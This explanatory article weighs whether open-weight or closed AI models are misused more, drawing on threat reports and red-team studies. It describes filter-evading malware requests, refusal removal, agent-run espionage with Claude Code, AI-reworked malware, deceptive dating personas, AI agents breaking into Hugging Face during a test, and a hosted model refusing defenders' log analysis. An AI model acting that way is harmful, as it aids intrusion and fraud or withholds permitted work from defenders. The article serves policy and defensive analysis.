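# Are open-weight or closed AI models misused more often? What incident reports and red-team tests show

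## Open-weight models, closed models and how misuse comes to light

The AI models behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini consist mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which determine how a model turns a request into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or with companies the developer has licensed, and everyone else uses the model through a service.

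People use both open-weight and closed models to write software, translate and draft text, and some use them for fraud, hacking and propaganda. A misuse incident is a case in which a person used a model to attempt or commit harm. Which kind of model is misused more often matters to governments deciding how freely developers may publish weights. Counting published incidents cannot show this, because a company can monitor its own service but nobody monitors a model running on a private computer.

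Many people call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. But the weights are enough to run a model and retrain it for a new purpose, so people can misuse it without rebuilding it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce once others have downloaded the weights. As an example, Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

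### Three forms of access

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can query to models whose developers publish weights, data and code without restrictions. Fewer categories, based on where a model runs and who can monitor it there, work better for tracing misuse.

With a closed service, the user sends requests to the developer or its licensed host, which can read them, block them and close the account. In hosted open-weight use, a company runs a published model on its own servers and sells access, and it too can log and block requests. In self-hosting, the user runs an open-weight model on hardware they control, and the developer sees none of the requests. The same model may be used both ways, so a count of "open-weight misuse" combines cases that leave a company log with cases that don't.

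A model can also start out closed and become open-weight later. When the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then sold access through a service, and published the weights last. Until then, GLM-5.3 was in practice a closed model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite this as an example of a staged release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

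In late 2026 the strongest closed models are some months ahead of the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), compared scores on a common scale on 3 December. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also closed, second, ahead of two other closed models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

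The capability gap between open-weight and closed models depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) overhauled its main index in October, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro already led the open-weight models in that ranking, although its weights did not become public until 4 November.

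A lag of three or four months probably doesn't hinder a fraudster, since older models can already write a convincing bank login page. It may matter more to someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software. The very largest open-weight models also take substantial computing power and skill to serve and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

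### Safeguards, and which of them survive a download

A safeguard is anything that makes harmful use of a model harder, and a provider usually combines several. Before training a model, the developer removes dangerous material from the training data. Once the model is built, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. The provider can then add filters, often smaller models, that screen each request and each answer. The provider can also monitor each customer's activity across many requests, and can ban customers.

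| Safeguard | Closed service | Hosted open-weight use | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Built into the model | Built into the model | Built in, but the user can supply the missing material |
| Training to refuse | Built into the model | Built in, unless the host offers an altered version | Built in, but the user can remove it |
| Input and output filters | The provider runs them | The host may run them | The user can leave them off |
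| Account monitoring | The provider can do it | The host can, if it keeps logs | None |
| Bans | The provider closes the account | The host closes the account; other hosts may sell the same model | None |

Only the safeguards in the first two rows, refusal training and data filtering, remain in place when someone downloads the weights. Refusal training is the weaker of the two, because a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Data filtering lasts longer, and Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences that developers add afterwards. However, it does little against phishing, because a fake login page uses the same code as a real one and the model needs no dangerous knowledge to write it.

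Anyone who self-hosts an open-weight model can choose not to run the filters its developer publishes with it. Tse and colleagues still see some value in these filters for preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated users.

Filters on closed services also have limits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that Google's investigators found in September 2025. It sent a fixed request to Gemini, received program code in reply and used that code to fetch and run a second piece of malware. Google judged that the request would probably not look malicious on its own. A filter that reads one message at a time would let it through. Detecting such a case requires context from the customer's other activity or from the malware itself.

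The provider of a closed model can also act on the misuse it finds. In the cases it described in February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the attackers' accounts and other assets, and Google used the findings to strengthen its filters and the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using and sharing copies of the old one.

### One phishing kit, followed through each form of access

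A phishing kit is a package of fake web pages and scripts that lets a buyer steal passwords or card numbers without knowing how to program. In June 2026 Google sued the alleged makers of one, a China-based network that it calls Outsider Enterprise. Google alleges that the kit used Gemini "and other artificial intelligence tools" to help scammers build sites quickly (Atkins, 2026, *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites*). According to an account of the filing quoted by the security writer Schneier in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, the group used Telegram to offer nearly 300 scam templates and explain how to build imitation sites with Gemini.

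Many people could notice this fraud. Victims lost money, and phone companies carried the fake text messages. ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* (2026) describes how the FBI and Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network operator Lumen, took part in the action against the phishing network. Far fewer could tie the fraud to a particular model. Google could search its own records, and anyone who got into the Telegram channels could read the instructions. Google also had its own reasons to publish, since the scammers were imitating its brands as well as using its model. News outlets reported the lawsuit, and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, then listed it as *Google Sues Chinese Cybercrime Group for Using Gemini AI in Large-Scale Scams* (2026).

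That title leaves out the "other" tools, which may have been closed or open-weight and may have built a few of the sites or most of them. The case is publicly recorded as a Gemini case because Gemini's owner investigated and sued.

If the same network had rented an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host would have the prompts and account details, and the developer would know nothing about the misuse unless it was also the host. Public knowledge of the misuse would then depend on the host keeping logs, reviewing them and choosing to publish what it found.

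Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language descriptions, removed a phishing application after researchers at the security firm Proofpoint found and reported it. In another case, KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026) traced pages impersonating a government agency to Lovable because the attackers had forgotten to replace the default icon in the browser tab. That oversight gave KELA its most direct evidence. The evidence pointed to the website builder but did not establish which model had written the code.

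Self-hosting removes the log. Victims, phone companies and police would still notice the fraud, because the fake pages and text messages would look the same, but they would have no way to connect it to a particular model. Investigators can sometimes tell that AI was involved. In Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), the security firm Huntress inferred this from hundreds of incidents in which no two phishing messages were identical. KnowBe4's *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* describes an extortion email that still contained a chatbot's introductory line about how it had formatted the message. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, found scam pages that mentioned the model's knowledge cutoff date, which narrows the candidates a little. None of these traces shows whether the model ran on a company's server or on the scammer's own machine.

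A criminal seller's claims can't be relied on to identify the model behind a product. Some products are wrappers, which are sold as independent models but pass requests to someone else's. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, an underground service sold this way, relied on commercial models. An investigator who believed the advertising would have attributed its users' activity to the wrong type of model.

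Without a seized computer, an exposed server or a revealing Telegram channel, a self-hosted version of the Outsider kit would most likely be recorded as AI-assisted phishing by an unknown model, or simply as phishing. A case's visibility is the chance that someone detects it, ties it to a particular model and makes it public. Of these three steps, self-hosting most hinders tying the case to a model.

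Closed providers have a further advantage in detecting misuse because they can draw on evidence from their own models. The May 2026 edition of the same tracker by Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on Google's investigations of break-ins at client organisations, its proactive research and Gemini itself. An outside security firm may have the first two sources, but nobody has anything like the evidence from Gemini for a self-hosted model.

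### What the reports count

The Outsider case is one lawsuit against one network. The Hacker News (2026) reports 9,000 fake websites and more than 1.59 million fraudulent web addresses, found over five months, and more than 100,000 estimated victims. ThaiCERT mentions a possible link to the theft of 3.8 million card records. Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) reports "more than a million scam websites", apparently because it counted addresses as sites. The case could count as one incident or several million depending on the unit, so comparing open-weight with closed models means little unless both are counted in the same unit.

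Companies publish threat reports on the misuse they find, and these reports often count banned accounts. A ban is the provider's decision, and it can come before any harm or long after it. One person may also hold many accounts.

An attempt is a request for harmful help, whether or not the model gave any. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-based group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week. Gemini refused its requests for tools that broke Google's rules, but the group also used Gemini throughout its operations for research and to fix its own code, so the case is neither a clear success nor a clear failure for the safeguards.

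An operation is a campaign against real targets, and establishing that one took place requires evidence from outside the chat log. Google had such evidence for another group, UNC6418, which used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, a phishing campaign targeted those same accounts. Google also saw groups generating propaganda articles and images but did not find the material in circulation.

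A malware sample is a single file, and one author can produce dozens of variants. Google collected many samples of HONESTCUE, but a single account had submitted them to a public virus-scanning site, which suggested that one person or a small group was still testing the idea. The number of victims is the closest measure of actual harm, but it is the hardest to attribute to a model, because fraud also requires web hosting, phone numbers and someone to move the money.

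Testers also count jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request its safeguards should block. They look for jailbreaks in red-team tests, deliberate attempts to make a model do what it should refuse, and commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model complied. Bengio and colleagues cite one project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. None of these safeguard failures had a victim. Success rates also depend heavily on how many tries the tester allows. If a single try works 10 per cent of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so the same model could be reported at either rate.

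Test results and field reports can match partly because misuse of some tools is easier to spot. KELA cites an April 2025 test by the security firm Guardio Labs that scored tools out of 10 for resistance to phishing requests, with higher scores meaning more resistance. ChatGPT got 8, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8. Proofpoint later reported tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses among its malicious detections. Lovable's weak safeguards may well have attracted scammers, but Lovable can also host the pages it builds, which puts its name in the address. Code that a scammer copies out of a chatbot has no such label.

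### Three meanings of "misused more often"

"Misused more often" can mean more cases in total. Police forces and bank fraud teams want to know this total because they have to deal with every case, however many people use the model. Published counts are the most direct evidence of it, though they cover only the cases that came to light.

"Misused more often" can also mean more cases per unit of use. A closed service with very many customers could produce most of the cases even if its customers were less likely than others to misuse it. Comparing rates requires knowing how much each type of model is used and correcting for differences in how often misuse comes to light. Closed providers know their own volume of use. There is almost no such figure for self-hosted models, since a download may lead to a million requests or to none.

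More misuse can also mean more added harm. Policy analysts call this marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what other models and tools already allow. The makers of the Outsider kit could have written their templates by hand, more slowly, or moved to another model if Google had shut them out. If an open-weight model would have served them equally well, Gemini added little to the harm, and so would one more open-weight release. By this measure, a model used in a thousand routine scams can matter less than one that enables a single attack nobody could otherwise have carried out. Bengio and colleagues warn against applying the test to one release at a time, because several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but add a great deal together.

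## Four readings of the record

People who argue about AI misuse draw four conclusions from the published cases. Some think that closed models account for most documented misuse and that fear of open weights goes beyond the evidence. Others think open-weight misuse is much more common than recorded, because nobody can see it. Several policy researchers think openness is the wrong thing to compare, since developers within each camp differ so much. Some scientists and officials think the data cannot support a comparison. Many people hold more than one of these views, and at least one prominent commentator has publicly doubted his own view.

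### Fear of open weights has outrun the evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that went wrong. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), a column in his newsletter The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that the episode reversed some leading labs' story that open models are the danger and well-guarded closed models are the defence. A closed model had carried out the attack, a commercially hosted model had refused to analyse the attack logs, and Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Ng concluded that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer".

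One incident cannot show which kind of model people misuse more, and this one was an accident. Ng argues more broadly that responsibility lies with users. He compares a model to a hammer, which its maker can make only so safe, and says that whether a model helps or harms depends more on how people use it than on how it was built. He still wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests, but he thinks a good part of AI safety work is now meant to stoke fear so that regulation will hold back the closed labs' competitors.

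Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, makes the related argument in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that a security team under attack cannot rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag the team's account. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. He argues that attackers ignore guardrails anyway, so defenders need the same capabilities. Delangue's business depends on open models, though that doesn't make him wrong. The larger problem is that his argument is about a benefit of open models, and criminals could still misuse them more than closed ones even if defenders can't do without them.

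Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models on the site Interconnects, thought an accidental release of Claude Mythos Preview would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk", a claim that events could refute. Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model, in April 2026. It could build sophisticated exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, without human help. Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders and warned that the fallout from wider spread "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Lambert judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 later reached the same level. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.AI published its weights, he wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed".

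By the end of October, Lambert was less sure. The month had brought so many disclosures of critical software flaws that people were calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) he largely stood by his argument but admitted to being "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He still thought a lot had to happen before a flaw led to actual harm. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a visiting Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still need to put such a page online and get people to open it.

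How much a lack of evidence proves depends on the kind of harm. If attackers had shut down a country's payment system, everyone would have known within hours, so the absence of such an event counts against predictions of disaster. Fraud and data theft can go unnoticed, so a lack of reports is much weaker evidence that they aren't happening. Even a conspicuous attack may never be traced to a model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, which doesn't establish that no such attack had happened.

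Ng, Delangue and Lambert do not count misuse on closed models. If criminals do prefer those models, one explanation is convenience. Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, summarises a 2026 threat report by the security firm CrowdStrike as suggesting that familiar hosted products remain the default because they are easy to reach and require no infrastructure. A scammer can open a chatbot account in minutes, while someone who wants to run a very large open-weight model must first find the hardware. Google found that underground sellers were passing requests to commercial models, which fits this explanation because those sellers had good reason to advertise independence from such models but did not build their own.

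The other explanation is that closed models are the most capable. But Ng also says that open-weight models have almost caught up. As that gap closes, criminals have less reason to choose a closed model for its capability, so the argument has to rest on convenience. Hosted open-weight models are convenient too, because using them requires an account but no hardware.

### Open-weight misuse is larger than the record

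In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys described a scan of open-weight models running on computers that anyone on the internet could reach. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, SentinelOne's executive director for intelligence and security research, likened the situation to an iceberg. He said that the industry, in its discussions of security controls, was ignoring "surplus capacity" that people were using for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal" (Reuters, republished in Carrier Management, 2026).

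The iceberg reading starts from the fact that developers cannot monitor self-hosted use. Tse and colleagues concede this, and their concession carries some weight because Z.AI co-wrote their framework. They add that a closed provider can attach watermarks or other labels to its model's output, while someone who runs the weights locally can leave them out. An investigator who recovers a fake image or a propaganda text may therefore have neither a log nor a label to work from.

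Criminals also have a motive to use models that nobody monitors. Researchers told Axios that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones, which gave attackers more options outside monitored services (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). If only the careful criminals leave those services, the public record will over-represent careless ones. Microsoft tests for misuse outside monitored services. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads its AI red team, said that the company's checks before release cover "internet-exposed, self-hosted, and tool-calling scenarios, where misuse can be high", according to Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*.

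George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, focuses on capability. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him telling a conference in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Kurtz also called models with their refusals removed "certainly problematic". But he does not oppose open weights. In July his company had joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that, according to CrowdStrike (2026), believes that securing AI "requires open models".

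Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, distinguishes between what a model can do and what it refuses to do. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," he says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A model a few months behind the best may be more dangerous if it refuses nothing, and SaferAI had just found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks SaferAI gave it. Papadatos disputes Delangue's view that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more. He argues that giving a ransomware gang and a hospital the same model helps the gang more, because the gang can change tactics in a week and the hospital can't. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

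Anthropic has made a similar argument. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the model's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", though they granted that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest here, as Delangue does on the other side.

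These arguments support two claims. Guerrero-Saade says that criminals are already using open-weight models out of sight. Kurtz, Papadatos and Anthropic's researchers mainly say that criminals could now use them to do serious damage. The second claim can be true without the first, because people may not use a capability they have. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the alteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called Hugging Face's collection of such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but a ready-made copy also serves people who couldn't do so or wouldn't bother.

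The weakness of the iceberg comparison is that nobody knows what share of misuse is hidden. Even if nine in ten published cases involved closed models, open-weight misuse would be more common overall if closed-model cases were more than nine times as likely to be discovered and traced to their model. That is quite possible, because self-hosting leaves little evidence. But the conclusion depends on the multiplier chosen, so the argument needs an estimate of hidden misuse that isn't inferred from the lack of published cases.

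### Openness is the wrong dividing line

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that sorting models into open and closed hides most of what matters about their risks. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but a group that broad includes models that a criminal could use in very different ways.

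Developers also differ in their safety practices. The think tank's 2024 assessment found that some companies had robust safety protocols while others had no structured framework. Meta had a framework but released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against it. Mistral, a French developer, had published rules for moderating inputs but no further capability tests. Özcan and colleagues write that, in practice, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

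Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also compare particular releases in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article for the news site Transformer. They recount that OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests. It trained a version to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands, and published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have run some privately, but outsiders had no way to tell.

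Closed developers' safeguards are just as uneven. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. SaferAI, by contrast, could not finish its hacking test on the closed Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. The specific model is therefore a better guide to how much resistance a criminal will meet than the fact that it is closed.

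If that is right, regulators should look at what a model can do and how its developer behaves. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues for controls on specific high-risk capabilities rather than whole models. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Reuters that labs are not responsible for every misuse of the open models they release but still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm and document risks. A developer's conduct can also change quickly. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but by November it had co-written one for open-weight models.

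This argument has limits. Misuse could vary widely within each group even if the group averages were far apart, and nobody cited here has measured either the variation or the difference between averages. Publishing weights also removes some of the differences between developers. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with unusual care but could not make its refusals last, and within months other people had produced hundreds of versions without them. That care could still affect which dangerous knowledge the model contained and whether OpenAI released it.

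Özcan and colleagues themselves consider openness relevant. They want developers to pass stricter checks before releasing more capable models openly, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Their evidence supports counting misuse model by model and noting the form of access for each case, but it gives no reason to expect that the form of access makes no difference.

### The data cannot support a comparison

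In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, examined how much AI models with widely available weights added to existing dangers. The *Public Safety* chapter of its report concluded that their marginal cybersecurity risk "remains unclear, and likely varies by attack vector" and with the attacker's existing skill.

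NTIA gave reasons on both sides. Altering an open-weight model took far fewer resources than training a new one, and might be easier than getting around a closed model's safeguards. On the other hand, attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit, which security testers use to simulate break-ins, and might not want to spend time and money rebuilding methods that worked. NTIA thought open weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception in the near term. It also asked for research on how jailbreaking a future closed model for help with weapons would compare with altering an open one.

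NTIA's suggestion that models might continue existing trends in hacking, and not drastically change them, is now dated. It came two years before Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on their own. NTIA's uncertainty about how open and closed models compare has held up better, because the newer models changed what attackers can do but gave no evidence of which kind of model attackers choose.

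In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. This standard makes evidence harder to supply because it requires estimating what a criminal would have done without the open-weight model.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, give the fullest recent statement of the problem in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They say that as more models spread it becomes "difficult to understand the extent of their spread, usage, and impacts", which makes it hard to weigh harms against benefits or to work out where an intervention would help. They think open-weight models have a greater potential for misuse. That doesn't establish how often people actually misuse them, and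 researchers are badly placed to find out. Casper and colleagues think this gap can be partly filled. They propose better methods for tracing where a model came from and what people do with it, and staged releases that let a developer watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how well technical safeguards prevent the misuse of open-weight models in the real world. OpenAI reported that even its maliciously retrained versions of gpt-oss did not reach high levels of dangerous capability. Neither that result nor the known weakness of refusal training shows how many people have tried to retrain a model to cause harm.

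Larger collections of cases will not necessarily help, because where researchers look limits what they can find. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) shows this with a related problem. The study drew its incidents from public catalogues of software flaws, searched with AI-related keywords, and from a register of AI harms of all kinds, then tried to sort them under a standard list of security weaknesses in language models. More than a third, 2,394 incidents, did not belong on the list because they concerned things like faulty facial recognition and discriminatory hiring tools. The paper calls this gap "a property of the sampling frame", meaning the set of places searched. Likewise, a collection of misuse cases built from closed companies' threat reports will consist mostly of closed-model cases, whatever criminals are doing elsewhere, and adding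 another hundred such reports would not correct this.

This scepticism is persuasive about overall rates, but it would go too far if it ruled out every comparison. A researcher who reads criminal forums or takes apart malware does not depend on a provider's willingness to publish, and may be able to compare open-weight and closed models within one kind of crime. The scepticism also does not settle who should bear the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of widespread catastrophe "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety" and that waiting for clear harm could have serious consequences. Lambert thinks those who predicted severe harm from the current models should have to show that it has occurred.

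### Where they disagree

**What evidence from outside the providers shows.** Ng and Guerrero-Saade could both expect closed companies' reports to be full of closed-model cases, so those reports can't show which of them is right. Evidence from malware, seized computers and criminal markets might. If closed models are just as dominant there, convenience probably explains much of the record. If open-weight models turn up far more often than in company reports, then those reports have missed a good deal of misuse. But outside investigators miss things too. Malware that sends requests to Gemini, as HONESTCUE did, has to contain some means of reaching Google's service, which investigators can find, while a phishing message written with a model on a private computer contains no such trace.

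**How much misuse is unseen.** The argument usually concerns self-hosted models, but companies with closed models also miss cases, such as when a customer splits a criminal project across several accounts. The comparison depends on how much larger the hidden share is for open-weight models and how much of the hidden activity is criminal. Guerrero-Saade's own description allows for plenty of legitimate use.

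**How to count against use.** Downloads are a poor substitute for the missing figures on self-hosted use. Casper and colleagues report that one version of gpt-oss gets more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, but some of those may be servers fetching another copy. The result also depends on the unit, because a rate per user counts a person who asks one question a week the same as a company that sends a million requests a day, while a rate per request gives the company far more weight. Özcan and colleagues' argument would require a separate rate for each model, and even less information exists for that.

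**Whether tests predict misuse.** Papadatos and Anthropic's researchers infer danger from what models agree to do in tests. Lambert points to the steps that remain between a working exploit and a victim. If compliance in tests predicts misuse, the least guarded models should appear in real cases more often than their popularity would explain. But criminals may choose models they already know, in which case a model could fail every test and still attract few of them.

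**Whether safeguards stop misuse or move it elsewhere.** In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026) interpreted the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believed powerful hacking capabilities could be kept from malicious users. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe also wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to the most advanced models. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that defenders lose out when rules restrict them "while capable models remain available for attackers" (Soni and Singh).

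Papadatos could accept much of that description and draw the opposite lesson, that developers should stop making such models available. The disagreement depends on what blocked users do next. If most give up, safeguards on closed services prevent harm, and each capable open-weight release removes some of that protection. If most switch models, stricter safeguards would make the closed companies' records look better while the same people continued their misuse where nobody could count it.

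## What closed-model companies report about their own services

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish threat reports on misuse of their closed models. At least six came out between February and September 2026. The companies can read users' requests, so the reports describe the activities of hackers, spies, fraudsters and propagandists in detail that outsiders rarely get. Only one of the six analyses a large set of accounts. The other five describe cases that the company picked, and none of the six gives the total number of accounts the company banned.

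### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards flagged some of these accounts, and Anthropic's investigators found others. The 832 are a subset of the accounts banned in that year, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify what the users had done. The researchers summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods kept by MITRE. This produced 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories.

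Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 832 users, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and about 65 per cent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered. So an "observed action" is often a request for code rather than an intrusion, and the study does not count victims.

About 80 per cent of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on the user's computer. The study has no matching figure for ordinary customers, many of whom may also use Claude Code, so this share doesn't show whether coding agents attract misuse. People who used only the chat interface had similar risk scores to people who used the agent.

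The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, an account can score well above zero with no known victim, or even with no clear intention to harm anyone. Guru and colleagues wanted the score to help defenders identify which cases deserve attention, and they state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

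The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic may have become better at catching serious users who were already there. The score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, the filters that flag suspicious activity, so a better classifier could raise an account's score even if the user's behaviour stayed the same. The selection rule may also have had an effect, since investigators probably learn most about the users who worry them.

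Guru and colleagues base their case for a real change in behaviour on what users asked for. Between the two halves of the year, searches for user accounts inside a target's systems rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while work on building attack tools fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. These shifts could mean that users were doing more of their work inside other people's networks. They could also have appeared without any change in behaviour if Anthropic had become better at detecting the users who were already doing so.

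The study also concludes that more people are using AI for hacking, but a sample chosen for its level of detail can't establish that. To show an increase, Anthropic would need to publish its total hacking-related bans for each period and explain how its detection had changed.

One group in the data, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, reached the maximum score of 100. Anthropic reported the group's activity in November 2025 as a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign. The operators broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. They gave Claude Code access to freely available security-testing tools through an agent framework, software that lets a model run commands and use tools over many steps. Claude then scouted networks, exploited flaws, moved between machines and extracted data, choosing what to do next and what to collect.

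GTG-1002 used 30 of the catalogued techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the campaign stood out because its operators had chained the steps together and let the model carry them out. Counting techniques would not reveal this, and counting incidents would give GTG-1002 the same weight as one person's request for help with a phishing email.

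This campaign is strong evidence that a closed model has helped with serious attacks, because the intrusions succeeded and Anthropic could see Claude's part in them. It is much weaker evidence that such attacks require a closed model. The framework was separate from Claude, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of the same setup.

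### Cases the companies chose to describe

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Anthropic writes that these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

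In one of them, a single French-speaking activist used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked, copied records of party members and donors, and then built a search engine to look up people connected with the political movement they opposed. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The requests initially appeared to Anthropic's systems to come from the customers who owned the keys.

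Another case involves a Russian espionage group. Anthropic says the group's activity matches public reporting on the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and reworked it until the products no longer detected it. In July 2026, Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, which involved hotel wifi networks, so evidence outside Claude's logs supports part of this case.

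In a much less technical case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to write messages for AI personas on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Models from other providers edited pictures and suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

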